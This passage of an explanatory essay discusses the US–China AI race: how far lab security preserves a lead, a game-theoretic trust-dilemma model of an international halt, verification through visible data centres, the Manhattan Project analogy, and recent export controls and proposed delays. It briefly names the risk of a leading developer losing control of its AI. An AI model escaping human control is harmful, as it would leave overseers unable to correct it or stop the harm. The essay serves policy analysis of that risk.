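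Aschenbrenner replies that laboratories can preserve the lead by protecting their secrets. Katzke and Futerman answer that perfect security is impossible because people can be bribed, threatened or persuaded, and that spies got into even the Manhattan Project. But imperfect security can still be useful. If better protection means that a theft cuts a six-month lead to four months instead of two, the leader has twice as long for safety work. However, protecting the lead does not reduce a rival's fear of losing, and might increase it.

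In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe how very strong security could be harmful if rival states were keeping AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This arrangement would work only if security kept out terrorists and criminals but still let states see and disrupt one another's work. They doubt that it would be stable and prefer an internationally agreed halt. They think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous because it would have to keep its lead, avoid war and control its own AI, among other things.

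Whether governments could agree on a halt depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this choice a trust dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is the better choice when p is above one in nine, so even fairly unreliable inspections might give states enough confidence to hold back.

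The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, p would have to be above one half, and if it were more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because they think the winner could lose control of its AI, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be worth far more, and he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could easily break out of it.

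Katzke and Futerman respond that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other states could observe. They concede that detection would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of training runs. That concession matters more now, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Stolen methods would make detection harder still by helping a state run a smaller project.

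### How laboratories and governments have reacted

The early nuclear race shows that leaders speed up when they fear a rival. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Emery and colleagues, the physicists went ahead partly because the US government did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was clear, so the rival did not have to be close. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

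Leaders in AI may also misjudge how close their rivals are. State of AI reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed. It also notes that practitioners and policymakers use public rankings to judge who leads. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, describes the best American models as still a step ahead, although the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025. A company that believed it had lost its lead might abandon a pause that a lead of four to six months would have allowed.

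The clearest recent reaction has been to try to slow the follower down. Anthropic blames China's small lag on evasion of export controls and on distillation. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against both, and that this would help efforts to engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. The American government has taken similar steps with its restrictions on renting chips abroad and its sanctions over the theft from Google. If these measures work, they will give American developers more time for safety work but will not require them to use it that way.

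Investment and secrecy also seem to be increasing. American companies are still investing heavily in data centres and chips, and Anthropic has kept some of its models and research details from outsiders. Neither is clearly a response to Chinese progress, because the companies also compete with one another and have other reasons to limit access to dangerous models. This evidence does not show that any laboratory has cut its safety work because a foreign rival was catching up.

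In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would be far longer than any developer's present lead, so rivals would have to slow down as well.
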